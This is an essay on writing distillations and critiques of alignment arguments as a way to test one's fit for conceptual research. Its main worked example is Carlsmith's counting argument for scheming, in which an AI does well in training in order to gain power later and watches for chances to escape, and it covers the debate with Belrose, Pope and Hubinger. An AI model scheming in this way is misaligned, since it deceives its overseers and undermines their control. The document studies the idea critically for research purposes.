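# Writing distillations and critiques of alignment arguments as a test of fit for conceptual research

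## What conceptual alignment research is and why people try it out by writing

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue what people want from them. Conceptual alignment research approaches this problem mainly through argument, definition and the analysis of hypothetical systems, with experiments and proofs in a supporting role. Because the field has no standard training and few jobs, career guides tend to suggest that people test their ability by explaining or criticising an existing argument in writing. The resulting text may well be useful to readers, but the guides mostly leave open how much it reveals about the writer's ability.

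### Conceptual, mathematical and empirical work

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK), a long report that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published in 2021 through the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a fairly pure example of conceptual research. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief could tamper with the cameras so that the screen still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. The system may have worked out what happened, and the problem is how to train it to tell its owners. The owners can only reward answers that look right to them, so the training might just as easily produce a system that reports whatever a person watching the screen would believe. In much of the report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu propose a training method, describe a possible AI on which it would fail, and try again.

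Empirical research on the same subject is quite different. One paper cited in *AI safety technical research*, a review of the field by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a search for latent knowledge inside existing language models. Mathematical research is closer to conceptual research. Scott Garrabrant's work on logical induction sets out what it would take for a reasoner to hold sensible probabilities about mathematical statements it has not yet proved, and the main result is a proof that an algorithm can do it. Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, distinguishes the two kinds of research by their output. A mathematical project ends in a proof, a counterexample or a new framework. Conceptual researchers use mathematics as one good tool for telling whether they have solved a problem, and their arguments are "rarely watertight", so they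 rely much more on judgement.

People in the field draw these lines in different places. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) used only two categories and put logical induction in the conceptual one, whereas Rogers-Smith later classed it as mathematics. In the comments, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) could not tell where his institute's software experiments belonged, since they tested ideas far outside current machine learning. He preferred two scales, one from today's kind of AI to novel kinds and the other from whiteboard work to coding. Steven Byrnes suspected that the real divide was whether a piece openly discusses superintelligence. adamShimi replied that the labels apply to pieces of research, not people, and classed one of Byrnes's posts as conceptual and another as applied. For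 someone testing their fit, Bensinger's scale from whiteboard work to coding matters most, because fit depends on the daily method of the work.

### Why aptitude for it is hard to see

Someone considering research engineering can learn a lot about their fit on their own. 80,000 Hours reports that Google DeepMind's safety team would probably interview anyone who shares its interests and can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic named a different task, writing a complex new feature or fixing a very serious bug in a major software library within a few weeks. Both rules of thumb date from 2022 or earlier. People can check whether they have completed either task without relying on anyone's opinion, for example by comparing their reproduced results with the paper's.

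Conceptual work offers nothing comparable. An essay on ELK can be fluent and wrong, with no experiment to reveal the mistake. Rogers-Smith asks conceptual researchers for strong taste and strong knowledge of the field because theory has poor feedback loops and people easily get lost in theory that does nothing for alignment.

The substitutes on offer are indirect. Rogers-Smith and 80,000 Hours both suggest asking whether one could have got into a top doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science, had one spent one's undergraduate years preparing for it. That is a guess about a life the person did not lead. ARC, which as of 2023 was open to hiring theorists without any research background, named four signs:

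- creativity, for instance in having ideas for solving ELK;
- experience of designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalising concepts;
- broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science;
- having thought a lot about alignment in particular.

A transcript can show a candidate's mathematical training. Creativity and long thought about alignment are closer to the ability conceptual research requires, but an outsider can hardly judge either without reading something the candidate has written or talking to them at length.

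Academic fields usually judge newcomers by their publications, but this also worked badly for conceptual alignment research. adamShimi complained in 2021 that machine-learning conferences and journals almost never accepted conceptual work, apart from workshops that count for little in applications for jobs or tenure. Experimental alignment research had grown quickly by then, partly because it drew on skills that universities teach. Conceptual research depended on the few newcomers who had spent long enough working through the Alignment Forum, an online forum for alignment research, to follow the discussions there.

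Junior jobs might have filled the gap, because in most kinds of research a beginner takes on a small part of somebody else's project and the people around them soon learn how good they are. But in May 2022 Rogers-Smith knew of only one organisation, ARC, that offered such contributor roles in theoretical research. Other theorists had to propose and lead their own projects, so a newcomer had to begin with arguably the hardest part of the job, choosing a question worth answering. 80,000 Hours now lists a few more places with such roles but still describes them as scarce.

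That leaves mentors, experienced researchers who read the trial work and advise its author. Rogers-Smith called conceptual research "particularly mentorship constrained". The AISafety.info page *How can I do conceptual, mathematical, or philosophical work on AI alignment?* warns that leading researchers already get too many requests, and suggests finding someone local who can teach generic research skills. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs newcomers with mentors, and in 2022 Rogers-Smith recommended it as a structured way to learn how a conceptual researcher thinks. But according to 80,000 Hours, MATS mentors now focus mainly on empirical research.

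### What people write

A test of fit is a short trial of a kind of work, done to learn whether one is suited to it before committing to it. Keeping the trial short matters in theoretical alignment work, which Rogers-Smith regards as much riskier than machine learning because it builds fewer transferable skills and earns less credibility outside the alignment community. Someone who finds out after three years that they are bad at it has less to fall back on than an engineer in the same position.

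Three kinds of writing serve as trials: distillations, critiques and extensions. A distillation makes someone else's argument or result easier to understand. (This is unrelated to distillation in machine learning, which means training one model on another's outputs.) A distillation of ELK might explain, to a reader who gave up on the original, why rewarding answers that look right could teach the system to answer as a fooled human would. A critique argues that an argument fails, or that it holds only under narrower conditions than its author claimed. A critique of ELK might argue that one of the failures it imagines requires an AI that no realistic training process would produce. An extension adds a new claim, definition, example or proposal, such as a training method that the ELK report does not consider. Good essays often combine all three.

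### How the advice arose

The practice of judging newcomers by their writing is apparently older than the guides that spread it. In *from math grad school to ai alignment*, an undated page for mathematicians, Critch advised them to develop technical writing skills, either by publishing at a top AI conference or by working out their own ideas for controlling superintelligent AI. Their next step depended on whether they impressed people at three research institutes.

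Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the fuller version in June 2021 in *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (Karnofsky 2021), written for people who give great weight to the long-run future. He sorted careers by aptitude because finding a suitable vacancy depends partly on luck, while anyone can try out an aptitude at home. For research on what he called core longtermist topics, his formula was to go very deep into a question until one holds an "inside view" of it, meaning a view based on one's own reasoning rather than on what others believe. The next steps were to write up the view with the reasoning laid open, on a site such as LessWrong or the EA Forum, where many people interested in these topics post, and then to discuss it.

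He suggested that one way to begin was to closely and critically review an existing argument, such as a chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or, for an easier start, a recent forum post. The writer would explain the parts they agreed with as clearly as possible, set out their main disagreements, or do both. He saw no need to "obsess" over originality. In his experience, people who write down even a conventional understanding in detail discover where they are confused, and often notice a point others have underrated.

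Karnofsky's category extended beyond alignment to forecasting, choosing between causes and allocating grants, and it included empirical work as well as philosophy. He treated communication as a separate aptitude, with its own section and tests, and described the research aptitude as reaching correct conclusions rather than conveying other people's conclusions better. By that division, the clarity of a finished distillation is evidence that its author can communicate. Its value as a test of research ability must come chiefly from what the author found out, or failed to find out, while writing it.

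He offered four milestones for telling whether one is on track:

1. The person is managing to set time aside and produce writing. Karnofsky expected this to be the hardest for many people, since nobody is making them do it.
2. In their own judgement, they have made and explained several points that are novel, valid and of some importance.
3. Upvotes, comments and private messages give them reason to think that at least several people agree, people whose judgement they respect and who think seriously about the subject.
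4. They are making connections that seem likely to lead to funding or jobs.

The second milestone does require originality. A person can start without a new idea but needs several to reach every milestone on the list. A series of clear explanations would meet the first milestone and perhaps bring in some upvotes and contacts, but it would still fall short of what Karnofsky was looking for.

Karnofsky's very rough guess was that someone who is an excellent fit should mostly reach the milestones within one year of full-time independent effort, or two to three years at one day a week. The part-time figure adds up to only 0.4 to 0.6 of a full-time year because he thought ideas keep developing between working days, so one day a week yields more than a fifth of the full-time progress. He counted from when a person decides to try and sets aside time, whether or not they then manage to use it.

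Karnofsky's guess is only about people who are an excellent fit. If he is right that they nearly always succeed within a year, then failing to do so is real evidence against a good fit. Success is harder to interpret, because its weight as evidence depends on how many people of middling ability would also succeed. He gave no figure for them, though he expected success to be rare in general. He recommended treating the attempt as a way to see whether the work is enjoyable, interesting and useful, not as a push for a job.

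A year later, in June 2022, Rogers-Smith's guide applied this advice to alignment specifically. The guide gives detailed instructions for empirical careers, many of them openly copied from experienced researchers. But beside the heading on how to test fit for conceptual research, Rogers-Smith wrote in brackets, "I don't really know, sorry," and asked theorists to send in better suggestions before offering some. Rogers-Smith thought fit depended partly on liking theory and being good at it, and partly on forming one's own views on alignment and having interesting things to say. To test the second part, the guide suggests first learning the basics, to about the level of an introductory seminar course. After that, there were two main options.

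The first option was to absorb a conceptual researcher's worldview, perhaps by reading and distilling some of their research. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, had called for more distillers that spring. A variant was to work through a reading list on Evan Hubinger's views and perhaps email him notes and disagreements. The second option was to spend about 50 hours reading up on a specific topic and then about 50 hours trying to say something new and interesting about it, such as a proposal for ELK. In the parallel passage on mathematical research, Rogers-Smith treats distillation as the easier exercise, which people can do instead if saying something new proves too hard.

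A hundred hours is roughly a twentieth of Karnofsky's full-time year, and Rogers-Smith expected correspondingly less from it. Rogers-Smith advised readers not to "update too much" if they ended up with little to say, because the point was to see whether they enjoyed the work and whether it felt productive, which tests temperament more than ability. Rogers-Smith also thought that Hubinger or ARC's Mark Xu would consider talking to someone who had produced something from one of these exercises. A piece written to inform its author could therefore also help them get a conversation with a researcher. These two purposes can conflict, because someone hoping to impress Hubinger has a reason to pick a topic they already find easy.

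### What became of the advice

Later guides kept the suggestions but not the apology. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, put out an audio edition of Rogers-Smith's guide in 2024 with "minor updates by Adam Jones"; one visible change is that it sends beginners to an alignment course instead of a list of readings. 80,000 Hours based its own review in large part on the same guide, and the version online in August 2026 still proposes summarising the papers of one researcher or on one topic. It also keeps the exercise of reading and then looking for new ideas, including for ELK, but now suggests 10 to 100 hours for the reading and another 10 to 100 for the ideas. The total can therefore be anything from about two and a half days' work to five weeks', which makes it hard to say what someone should conclude if they don't come up with any ideas.

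Rogers-Smith listed the exercise under testing fit, whereas 80,000 Hours lists it under getting a job, as a possible next step after the basics. Its passage on predicting one's fit for theory relies instead on the hypothetical doctoral place and ARC's four signs. 80,000 Hours also omits Rogers-Smith's warning against reading too much into a poor result. AISafety.info, in a version from October 2024, likewise presents distillations and critiques of key posts as a way into conceptual work. It adds that writers should not count on feedback unless they ask for it, and that a mentor saves time but isn't necessary.

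The apparent agreement among these guides is weak evidence that the advice works, because the guides are not independent. 80,000 Hours drew on Rogers-Smith, AISafety.info links to Rogers-Smith, and Rogers-Smith sent readers to Karnofsky's post. The earliest sources in this chain offer one man's "very rough impression" and an admission of ignorance. None of the guides includes any follow-up of the people who took the advice.

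Other writers disagree with parts of it. *AGI safety career advice* (Ngo, 2023) advises most newcomers to put empirical skills first. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, by tsvibt, disagrees more sharply (it probably dates from late 2025 or after, since its commenters discuss GPT-5). tsvibt, who reports about a decade of work on the problem and some mentoring "with unknown success", tells beginners to read a little of Eliezer Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing and not much more. The essay advises them to break five complete proposals for safe AI, later invent and break one or two of their own, and break more from the literature. tsvibt argues that people who cannot doubt their own ideas until they find the fundamental reason those ideas fail will contribute nothing significant to the hard parts of the problem. The essay tells readers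 that they "may not be cut out for this research" and that this is fine.

That programme includes critique and extension but not distillation. The disagreement is about whether the existing literature asks the right questions. If it does, a beginner who absorbs a senior researcher's worldview gets good tools early and can correct its errors later. tsvibt thinks the field has failed even to state its important problems. In that case, careful distillation mostly trains people to defer, and the person who does it best may be the least likely to notice what is missing. tsvibt admits to offering this advice without evidence or justification, but the guides that recommend distillation don't offer any either.

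Using a distillation or critique as a test of fit raises two questions. The first is what the piece shows about its writer, and in particular how well its quality predicts good conceptual research later on. Psychologists who design tests would call this predictive validity. The second is who can judge the piece. The writer, a mentor if there is one, and the forum voters, whose votes the site adds up into a score called karma, may all disagree. If two competent judges cannot give the same essay roughly the same mark, the test lacks reliability, and its marks will not predict much, even if the essay might reveal a lot to someone who knew how to read it.

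## What explaining an argument shows about the writer

To explain an argument, a distiller has to find the conclusion, state the premises, supply any steps the source leaves out, invent an example of their own, and say what would make the argument fail. A careful paraphraser can do the first two without seeing how the premises and conclusion connect, but the other three are much harder to fake.

### The counting argument

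In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He puts the chance at about 25% for a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its own situation and is trained with standard methods. One of his reasons is the counting argument, which Evan Hubinger and Mark Xu had made in earlier forms.

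Suppose that developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. Their training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adjusts the system's internal numbers in small steps towards whatever earns more reward. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of system that could end up scoring well. One simply wants gold coins. Another wants something that nearly always comes along with gold coins, and a third wants the reward itself. A schemer wants something further off, such as paperclips over all of time, and collects coins because it expects good performance now to help it gain power later. The argument then runs as follows:

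1. Each kind of non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal in order to score well.
2. Schemers can have a very wide range of goals (paperclips, staples, happiness), provided that scheming really is a good way to gain power.
3. So there are more possible schemers that score well than possible non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

### What each part of an explanation reveals

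The conclusion is easy to overstate. It is about what to expect "other things equal", while Carlsmith's 25% estimate also reflects many other considerations, several of which count against scheming. A writer who keeps the two apart has at least read closely, but may have only copied the fourth step along with its qualification.

Carlsmith numbers his premises, so a writer can get them all right by rewording them. Writers are most likely to leave out the proviso in the second premise, which is there because scheming might not work. For instance, training might keep changing a system's goals however well it performs. A system that loves paperclips and collects coins to protect that love would then lose it anyway. Unlike repeating the proviso, explaining why it is there takes some understanding. When a source scatters its premises over twenty pages of prose, even listing them takes judgement,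 because the writer has to decide which sentences the conclusion depends on.

The missing step in the counting argument comes between its third and fourth lines. The number of possible schemers tells us what SGD will select only if we also know something about how SGD selects. The most natural way to fill the gap is to assume that SGD is equally likely to pick any individual system that scores well, as if drawing names from a hat. A distiller could write the point as a small formula:

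odds of a schemer = (number of schemers ÷ number of non-schemers) × (average chance of picking a given schemer ÷ average chance of picking a given non-schemer)

The first three steps establish only that the first ratio is large. The fourth also requires that the second ratio not be small enough to cancel it. Carlsmith shows that it easily might be. He imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the space of goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome those odds. Carlsmith cites a friend's estimate, which he did not check, that a very large training run may have more than a million steps. Gradient descent would therefore tend to favor a non-schemer if having one was worth 100 steps of training.

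A writer who finds this gap has noticed that one sentence doesn't follow from the one before, which is much of what conceptual researchers do. Writers who fake the explanation usually use a vague connecting word, as in "Since schemers are so much more common, training will naturally tend to produce one," where "naturally" replaces the missing reason. Carlsmith points out the assumption himself a few paragraphs after the numbered steps, so a writer could just paraphrase him. The exercise reveals more if the writer tries to explain the fourth step before reading on, or picks a source with a gap its author didn't notice.

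Carlsmith's example of the problem is about restaurants. If Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is weak evidence about where Bob ate, because he may just prefer Mexican food. Replacing the restaurants with bookshops would not count as a new example. A more useful one might involve a museum hiring a night guard. A hundred applicants all do well in a trial week. One wants to be a guard, and the other 99 want the keys, each for a different theft. If the museum picks an applicant at random, it almost certainly hires a thief. But if planning a theft makes people slower on their rounds, and the museum keeps whoever is fastest, then the number of thieves hardly affects who gets the job.

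A writer who can say where their own example stops working probably understands the original argument. The guard example fits Carlsmith's proviso that scheming must be worthwhile, because thieves with no hope of getting away with anything would have no reason to behave well in the trial week. It doesn't fit how training selects a system, because the applicants exist before the museum chooses among them, whereas SGD builds a system gradually and may never get near some of the candidates.

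Many distillations end with a list of limitations, which is easy to write without understanding the argument. "The argument rests on uncertain assumptions about future AI" would fit almost any paper in the field. It is more useful to name a premise and say what would undermine it. For example, schemers have to do extra reasoning to work out how collecting coins serves their long-term goal and to watch for chances to escape. If that reasoning lowers their reward enough, SGD will favour non-schemers as a group and the second ratio in the formula will shrink. A distiller should be able to say that this matters, but can leave it to a critic to judge whether it happens.

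### A weak summary and a strong one

A weak summary of the counting argument might read:

> Carlsmith points out that only a few specific goals would lead an AI to do well in training honestly, whereas almost any long-term goal could lead it to do well in order to gain power. Because there are so many more possible schemers than non-schemers, we should expect training to produce a schemer unless something prevents it.

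A stronger one of similar difficulty might read:

> Almost any long-term goal could lead an AI to do well in training as a way of gaining power, if that strategy works, whereas only a few goals would lead it to do well honestly. Schemers therefore outnumber honest AIs among the possible high scorers, but this makes scheming more likely only if training picks among high scorers more or less at random. Training might instead favour the rarer honest kind, because scheming takes extra thought that could lower an AI's score. Carlsmith therefore treats the many routes to scheming as a reason to give it serious weight, but doesn't rely on the count alone.

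The weak summary is clear and nearly accurate, and a beginner might even prefer it because it is shorter and can be read without pausing. But someone could have written it without noticing that anything was missing. The strong summary commits its author to a claim about where the argument could fail. A knowledgeable reader can check that claim, and it is informative even if it is wrong.

The final sentences of the strong summary refer to Carlsmith's distinction between a "strict" and a "hazy" counting argument, which is easy to lose. The strict version infers likelihood directly from numbers, and he says he can't yet make sense of it. The hazy version, which does move him, is that there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so without a strong reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantive weight. He admits this is informal and wishes he could separate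 it into more principled parts. He also worries that he may find it convincing only because people around him take scheming seriously.

A distiller could also show how much the probability of a schemer depends on what one counts. Someone with no idea what SGD favours might spread their belief evenly over individual systems, and would be nearly certain of a schemer. If they spread it evenly over the four kinds of system instead, they would give schemers a 25% chance. Carlsmith did not reach his own 25% this way. He describes it as a rough attempt to quantify his view after weighing everything in the report. Working out which of these starting points is reasonable would go beyond explaining his argument to extending it.

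### The skills that Wentworth thought were scarce

*Call For Distillers* (Wentworth, 2022) gives the best-known account of what makes distillation hard. It distinguishes independent distillers, who explain published research, from adjunct distillers, who work with a researcher or small team and regularly write up their thinking. Wentworth expected independent distillers to be limited mainly by their ability to come up with novel examples and to reduce a piece of mathematics to its core intuitive story. For the counting argument, that story would be that the number of options of each kind matters only to the extent that the choice among them is blind. Both skills are hard to fake by paraphrasing.

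Wentworth also wanted distillers who could write or draw clearly and do most of the work of bridging the communication gap themselves. A person can lack these skills and still be a good researcher. He says many technical alignment researchers, himself included, are bad to mediocre at writing up their ideas. After he had the rough mathematics for one of his results on abstraction, he took about two months to publish it because explaining it decently was so much work, and he still didn't think the explanation was all that good. An awkward distillation with a good new example is therefore better evidence of research ability than an elegant one without one.

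Wentworth's example of an adjunct distiller was Mark Xu, who had worked with both Hubinger and Paul Christiano and written what Wentworth called decent distillations of some of their thoughts. Wentworth believed Xu had done this with the aim of doing technical research later, and expected this to become a common path. By then Xu had co-authored the ELK report. His career fits the idea that distilling reveals research ability, but other explanations fit about equally well. Xu may have learned a great deal from working closely with two leading researchers, and they may have worked with him because they already thought he was good. Wentworth was also looking for someone who illustrated the role well, so he was unlikely to mention people who had distilled for a year without success.

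### Why a poor first piece says little

Many people took up distillation after *Call For Distillers*, though the post may not have been the cause. A later commenter on the post thought some of the results were great, but many felt "kinda meh", and the commenter had started to flinch at titles containing the word "distillation". The commenter suggested that good distillation takes a lot of skill, but people naturally write distillations as part of learning something, so most of the writers "aren't skilled yet". The commenter had sometimes recommended the practice and still thought it basically reasonable for learners, but it made good distillations harder to find. Wentworth had asked for distillers who would invest in the skill, and the community had responded with things like distillation contests.

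That is one reader's impression, not a count, but it agrees with Wentworth's warning that newcomers may need practice before they produce very good distillations. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) introduced a six-week course that developed around his post. Its organisers wrote that they weren't sure what makes a distillation great. They planned two weeks on the value and craft of distillation before any writing began. One applicant suggested writing something short in the first week instead, because they thought getting feedback on real drafts was probably by far the best way to improve.

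If most first attempts are disappointing, including those by people who later become good, then a disappointing first attempt is weak evidence that the writer is a poor fit. As an invented example, suppose that one newcomer in ten would go on to do good conceptual research, and that 80% of those people write a poor first distillation, compared with 95% of everyone else. A poor first piece then lowers the chance that its writer would go on to do good research from 10% to about 8.6%, while a good one raises it to about 31%. But the second figure depends on how strictly readers judge. If they also accept fluent paraphrases, so that 15% of the others pass instead of 5%, a piece judged good raises the chance only to about 13%.

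This is consistent with Holden Karnofsky's view that someone who is an excellent fit should mostly be on track after a year of full-time effort, since a year allows for many pieces and corrections. After a first piece, it is more useful to look at whether the second one fixes what was wrong. If someone glosses over a missing step in March and spots one unprompted in May, the two drafts together show more about the writer than either does alone.

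### Why a feeling of understanding is not enough

It would be much quicker to read the counting argument and ask oneself whether one understands it. But people are often wrong about this, and they tend to find out when they try to explain. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on who is most prone to the illusion, describes their procedure:

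1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

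Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so general overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. Warning people that they would have to explain reduced the drop but did not eliminate it, according to a passage from the 2002 paper quoted on the blog Skeptophilia.

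Later studies have found the basic effect again. *Understanding, fast and shallow* cites reports of it in novice and expert adults, which suggests that experience does not reliably prevent it. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, extended the work to children, with 48 in each of three grades from kindergarten to fourth grade. Keil also co-wrote the original study, so the 2004 study was not an independent check.

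The best-known failures to replicate concern a different claim. Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, reported that explaining how a policy works made people's attitudes to it more moderate, whereas listing reasons for their preference did not. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the experiment behind that comparison twice, with 306 and 405 people, and another experiment from the 2013 paper with 343. None of the key effects was statistically significant. FORRT's entry on the study in an online atlas of replications lists another failed attempt from 2023. These results don't undermine the 2002 finding, but they make it risky to conclude that explaining an argument humbles people while listing reasons for it doesn't.

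There is also some doubt about what the drop measures. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) suggest in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* that part of it may come from people misreading the rating question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) describes how that could happen. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair a phone with it, not how short-range radio behaves. So people may rate how well they understand what a thing does, and realise only when they start explaining that the question was about its mechanism.

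Distillers can make the same mistake. They may know that people use the counting argument to show that scheming is a serious risk, and think this means they know how the argument reaches that conclusion. If they never discovered the difference, they would write the weak summary above. So trying to explain the argument is still useful to them, even if misreading accounts for part of the laboratory effect.

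Findings about how well people understand zippers apply to arguments about AI mostly by analogy. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should seriously consider whether scientists have the illusion about their own explanations, but its psychological evidence comes from ordinary people. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that one cause may be a belief that one already knows whatever one can easily look up. A distiller who writes with Carlsmith's report open can easily look up any step of its argument, so they may make this mistake. Writing the first draft with the report closed is a better check of understanding, because the writer can't borrow a sentence from it when they can't explain a step themselves.

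The effect also appears in experts, so discovering a gap this way is not a sign of poor aptitude. Rozenblit and Keil measured how people rated their own understanding but did not track who later became good at explaining things. For a test of fit, the writer's response to the gap is probably more telling. They may go back and work out how SGD would have to choose, or they may write "naturally" and carry on.

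## What criticising an argument shows about the writer

A critic claims that an argument fails, while a distiller can stop after saying what would make it fail. The critic also has to expect an answer from the people who believe the argument. How much ability a critique takes depends on which part of the argument it targets.

### Kinds of critique

Critics could go after Carlsmith's counting argument in at least five ways:

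| What the critique hits | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A misreading | "Carlsmith is wrong that training will almost certainly produce a schemer." (He puts the chance at about 25%.) | Careless reading |
| A false premise | Honest systems don't need very specific goals, because many slightly different goals would score equally well. | Knowledge of the subject |
| An invalid step | Schemers could be more numerous and still be less likely, because SGD doesn't choose at random. | Close attention to how the claims connect |
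| An ignored alternative | A system might do well through a bundle of habits, without any overall goal. | Thinking of something the text leaves out |
| A conclusion weaker than advertised | The argument is a reason to take scheming seriously, but people cite it as proof that scheming is likely. | A sense of how much support each premise gives |

A critique that rests on a misreading counts against the critic, unless several careful readers misread the same sentence, in which case the sentence is probably unclear. People who have trained many neural networks have an advantage in disputing premises about training, so their success at it is weak evidence of conceptual ability. Finding invalid steps is a fairer test for newcomers because everything they need is in the text. Identifying alternatives that the argument ignores is closest to original research, and a critic who works out such an alternative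 in detail has written an extension.

### The ideological Turing test

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, a way to check whether critics understand what they are criticising. He was responding to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals could explain conservative views accurately but conservatives couldn't explain liberal ones. In Caplan's version of Alan Turing's test for machines, he would enter a chat room with five liberal social scientists, liberal readers would question all six for an hour, and the readers would then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would have to pass as a libertarian in the same way.

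A simpler version is enough for a written critique. The critic restates the argument without showing disagreement and asks people who hold the view whether they accept it as their own. If they want to change something, the critic learns which version they believe, ideally before spending much time refuting a different one.

People can sometimes pass the check by picking up the right vocabulary, which is why Caplan's hour of questions is more demanding than a single paragraph. A fair restatement may also fail because people who hold the view reject it for making their view look vague. And people who share a conclusion may have reached it by different reasoning, so that no single restatement satisfies them all, as happened in the dispute over the counting argument.

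### A parallel argument about overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, attacks the step from numbers to likelihood. The authors built an argument of the same form about overfitting, which is when a neural network fits its training examples but gets new ones wrong:

1. A network has to implement a fairly specific function to do well on new examples.
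2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples.
3. So there are more possible networks that overfit than networks that generalise.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select one that overfits.

The conclusion is false, since neural networks usually do generalise, at least imperfectly. Belrose and Pope illustrate how badly the argument fails with a network that other researchers had trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each. A function here is a complete list of answers, and the number of possible functions has about 430 million digits. The training set had only 992 problems, so the number of functions that fit it perfectly also has about 430 million digits. A function picked at random from these would get only about 5,000 of the remaining questions right, whereas the real network learned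 to answer questions it had never seen.

Belrose and Pope anticipated a defender's reply that networks can't represent all those bad functions. They cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would give 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5%. So bad networks exist, often quite close to the good ones, but SGD doesn't find them.

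They argue that both counting arguments depend on the principle of indifference, under which we give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. They reject the principle because its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, if we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event has a 50% chance.

Belrose and Pope also try to answer a possible reply, based on the philosopher Michael Huemer's suggestion that indifference should apply only to whatever is most basic in the explanation. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, we might be allowed to count goals but not behaviours, which would rule out the argument about overfitting but not the one about scheming. They therefore argue that goals are only a way of describing patterns in behaviour. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps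 0.1% or less.

### The replies

Evan Hubinger, who had made an earlier form of the counting argument, replied in the comments that the critics had basically no chance of passing his ideological Turing test. He granted that some people make the simpler argument they had rebutted. But he thought they had counted functions when they should have counted the programs or networks that implement those functions, since a simple function can be implemented in many more ways than a complicated one.

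Hubinger's own example was a set of data points on a line. Suppose, using invented numbers, that SGD chooses among programs exactly 100 bits long. A program that computes the line needs 20 bits and the other 80 can be anything, so there are 2⁸⁰ such programs. A program that memorises the points needs 60 bits for its table and the other 40 determine what it does everywhere else, so there are 2⁴⁰ of these. The memorising programs compute far more *different* functions, but the programs for the line outnumber them by about a trillion to one. The third step of the overfitting argument is therefore false when we count programs, but this doesn't discredit counting in general.

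The critics' side answered that Hubinger still had to argue that there are more schemers among the possible settings of a real network's parameters. It is easy to see why there might be more among functions, but the question about parameters is empirical, and the answer could easily be no. Hubinger said he had no airtight proof that deception was likely in neural networks, and that he didn't think anyone understood the space of parameters well enough to count over it effectively.

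Carlsmith welcomed the critique but objected to a different part of it. He relied on the hazy version of the counting argument, not the strict one, and Belrose and Pope had replied that an equally hazy argument would have led us to expect overfitting. Carlsmith accepted this and thought it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had seen the evidence.

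He extended his restaurant example to show why. Suppose we learn that Bob went golfing last week, although his city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. We were wrong to expect a film, but we have learned little about where Bob eats. Likewise, SGD's avoidance of overfitting is evidence about scheming only if both have the same explanation. A critic would have to name the property that SGD favours and show that schemers lack it. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but some people think it would favour schemers, because schemers can have very simple goals.

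Carlsmith also rejected the post's claim to have surveyed the main arguments for scheming. His report discusses two others that depend on the path SGD takes during training. In one, a system first acquires a goal that merely correlates with good performance and only later realises that scheming would serve that goal.

### What a mentor could learn from the dispute

Belrose and Pope identified an invalid step in the counting argument, from its third line to its fourth. Their parallel argument is good evidence that nobody should make that step by counting functions. It is a weaker objection to Carlsmith, who had flagged the gap himself. Hubinger disputed a premise of the parallel argument, which weakens the analogy but doesn't establish that schemers are common among real networks. Carlsmith objected that Belrose and Pope's post ignored alternatives and supported a weaker conclusion than they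 claimed. Their figure of 0.1% looks especially hard to defend, because it requires all the arguments for scheming to fail, including the two that the post left out.

A mentor could learn something about the critics without deciding who was right about scheming. They tested a pattern of reasoning on a case where everyone knows the answer, worked the case through with real numbers, and looked up an experiment to rebut the most natural reply. Conceptual researchers need these habits, which would still be good signs even if Hubinger were right about everything. But the critics cut the proviso that scheming must be worthwhile when they quoted Carlsmith's premises, and they mentioned his preference for the hazy argument only late in the piece. Neither lapse undermines their main objection, but a mentor could fairly ask for a more complete restatement next time.

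The comments may reveal more about the writer than the post does. One commenter had read a draft that attributed the mistake to counting functions instead of parameter settings, and thought the published version was weaker without this explanation. Belrose replied that she didn't consider indifference over functions a special mistake, because she thought indifference reasoning was wrong in general. So she knew of the distinction Hubinger was emphasising and had a reason for not relying on it. A mentor who read only the post might have assumed that she had missed it.

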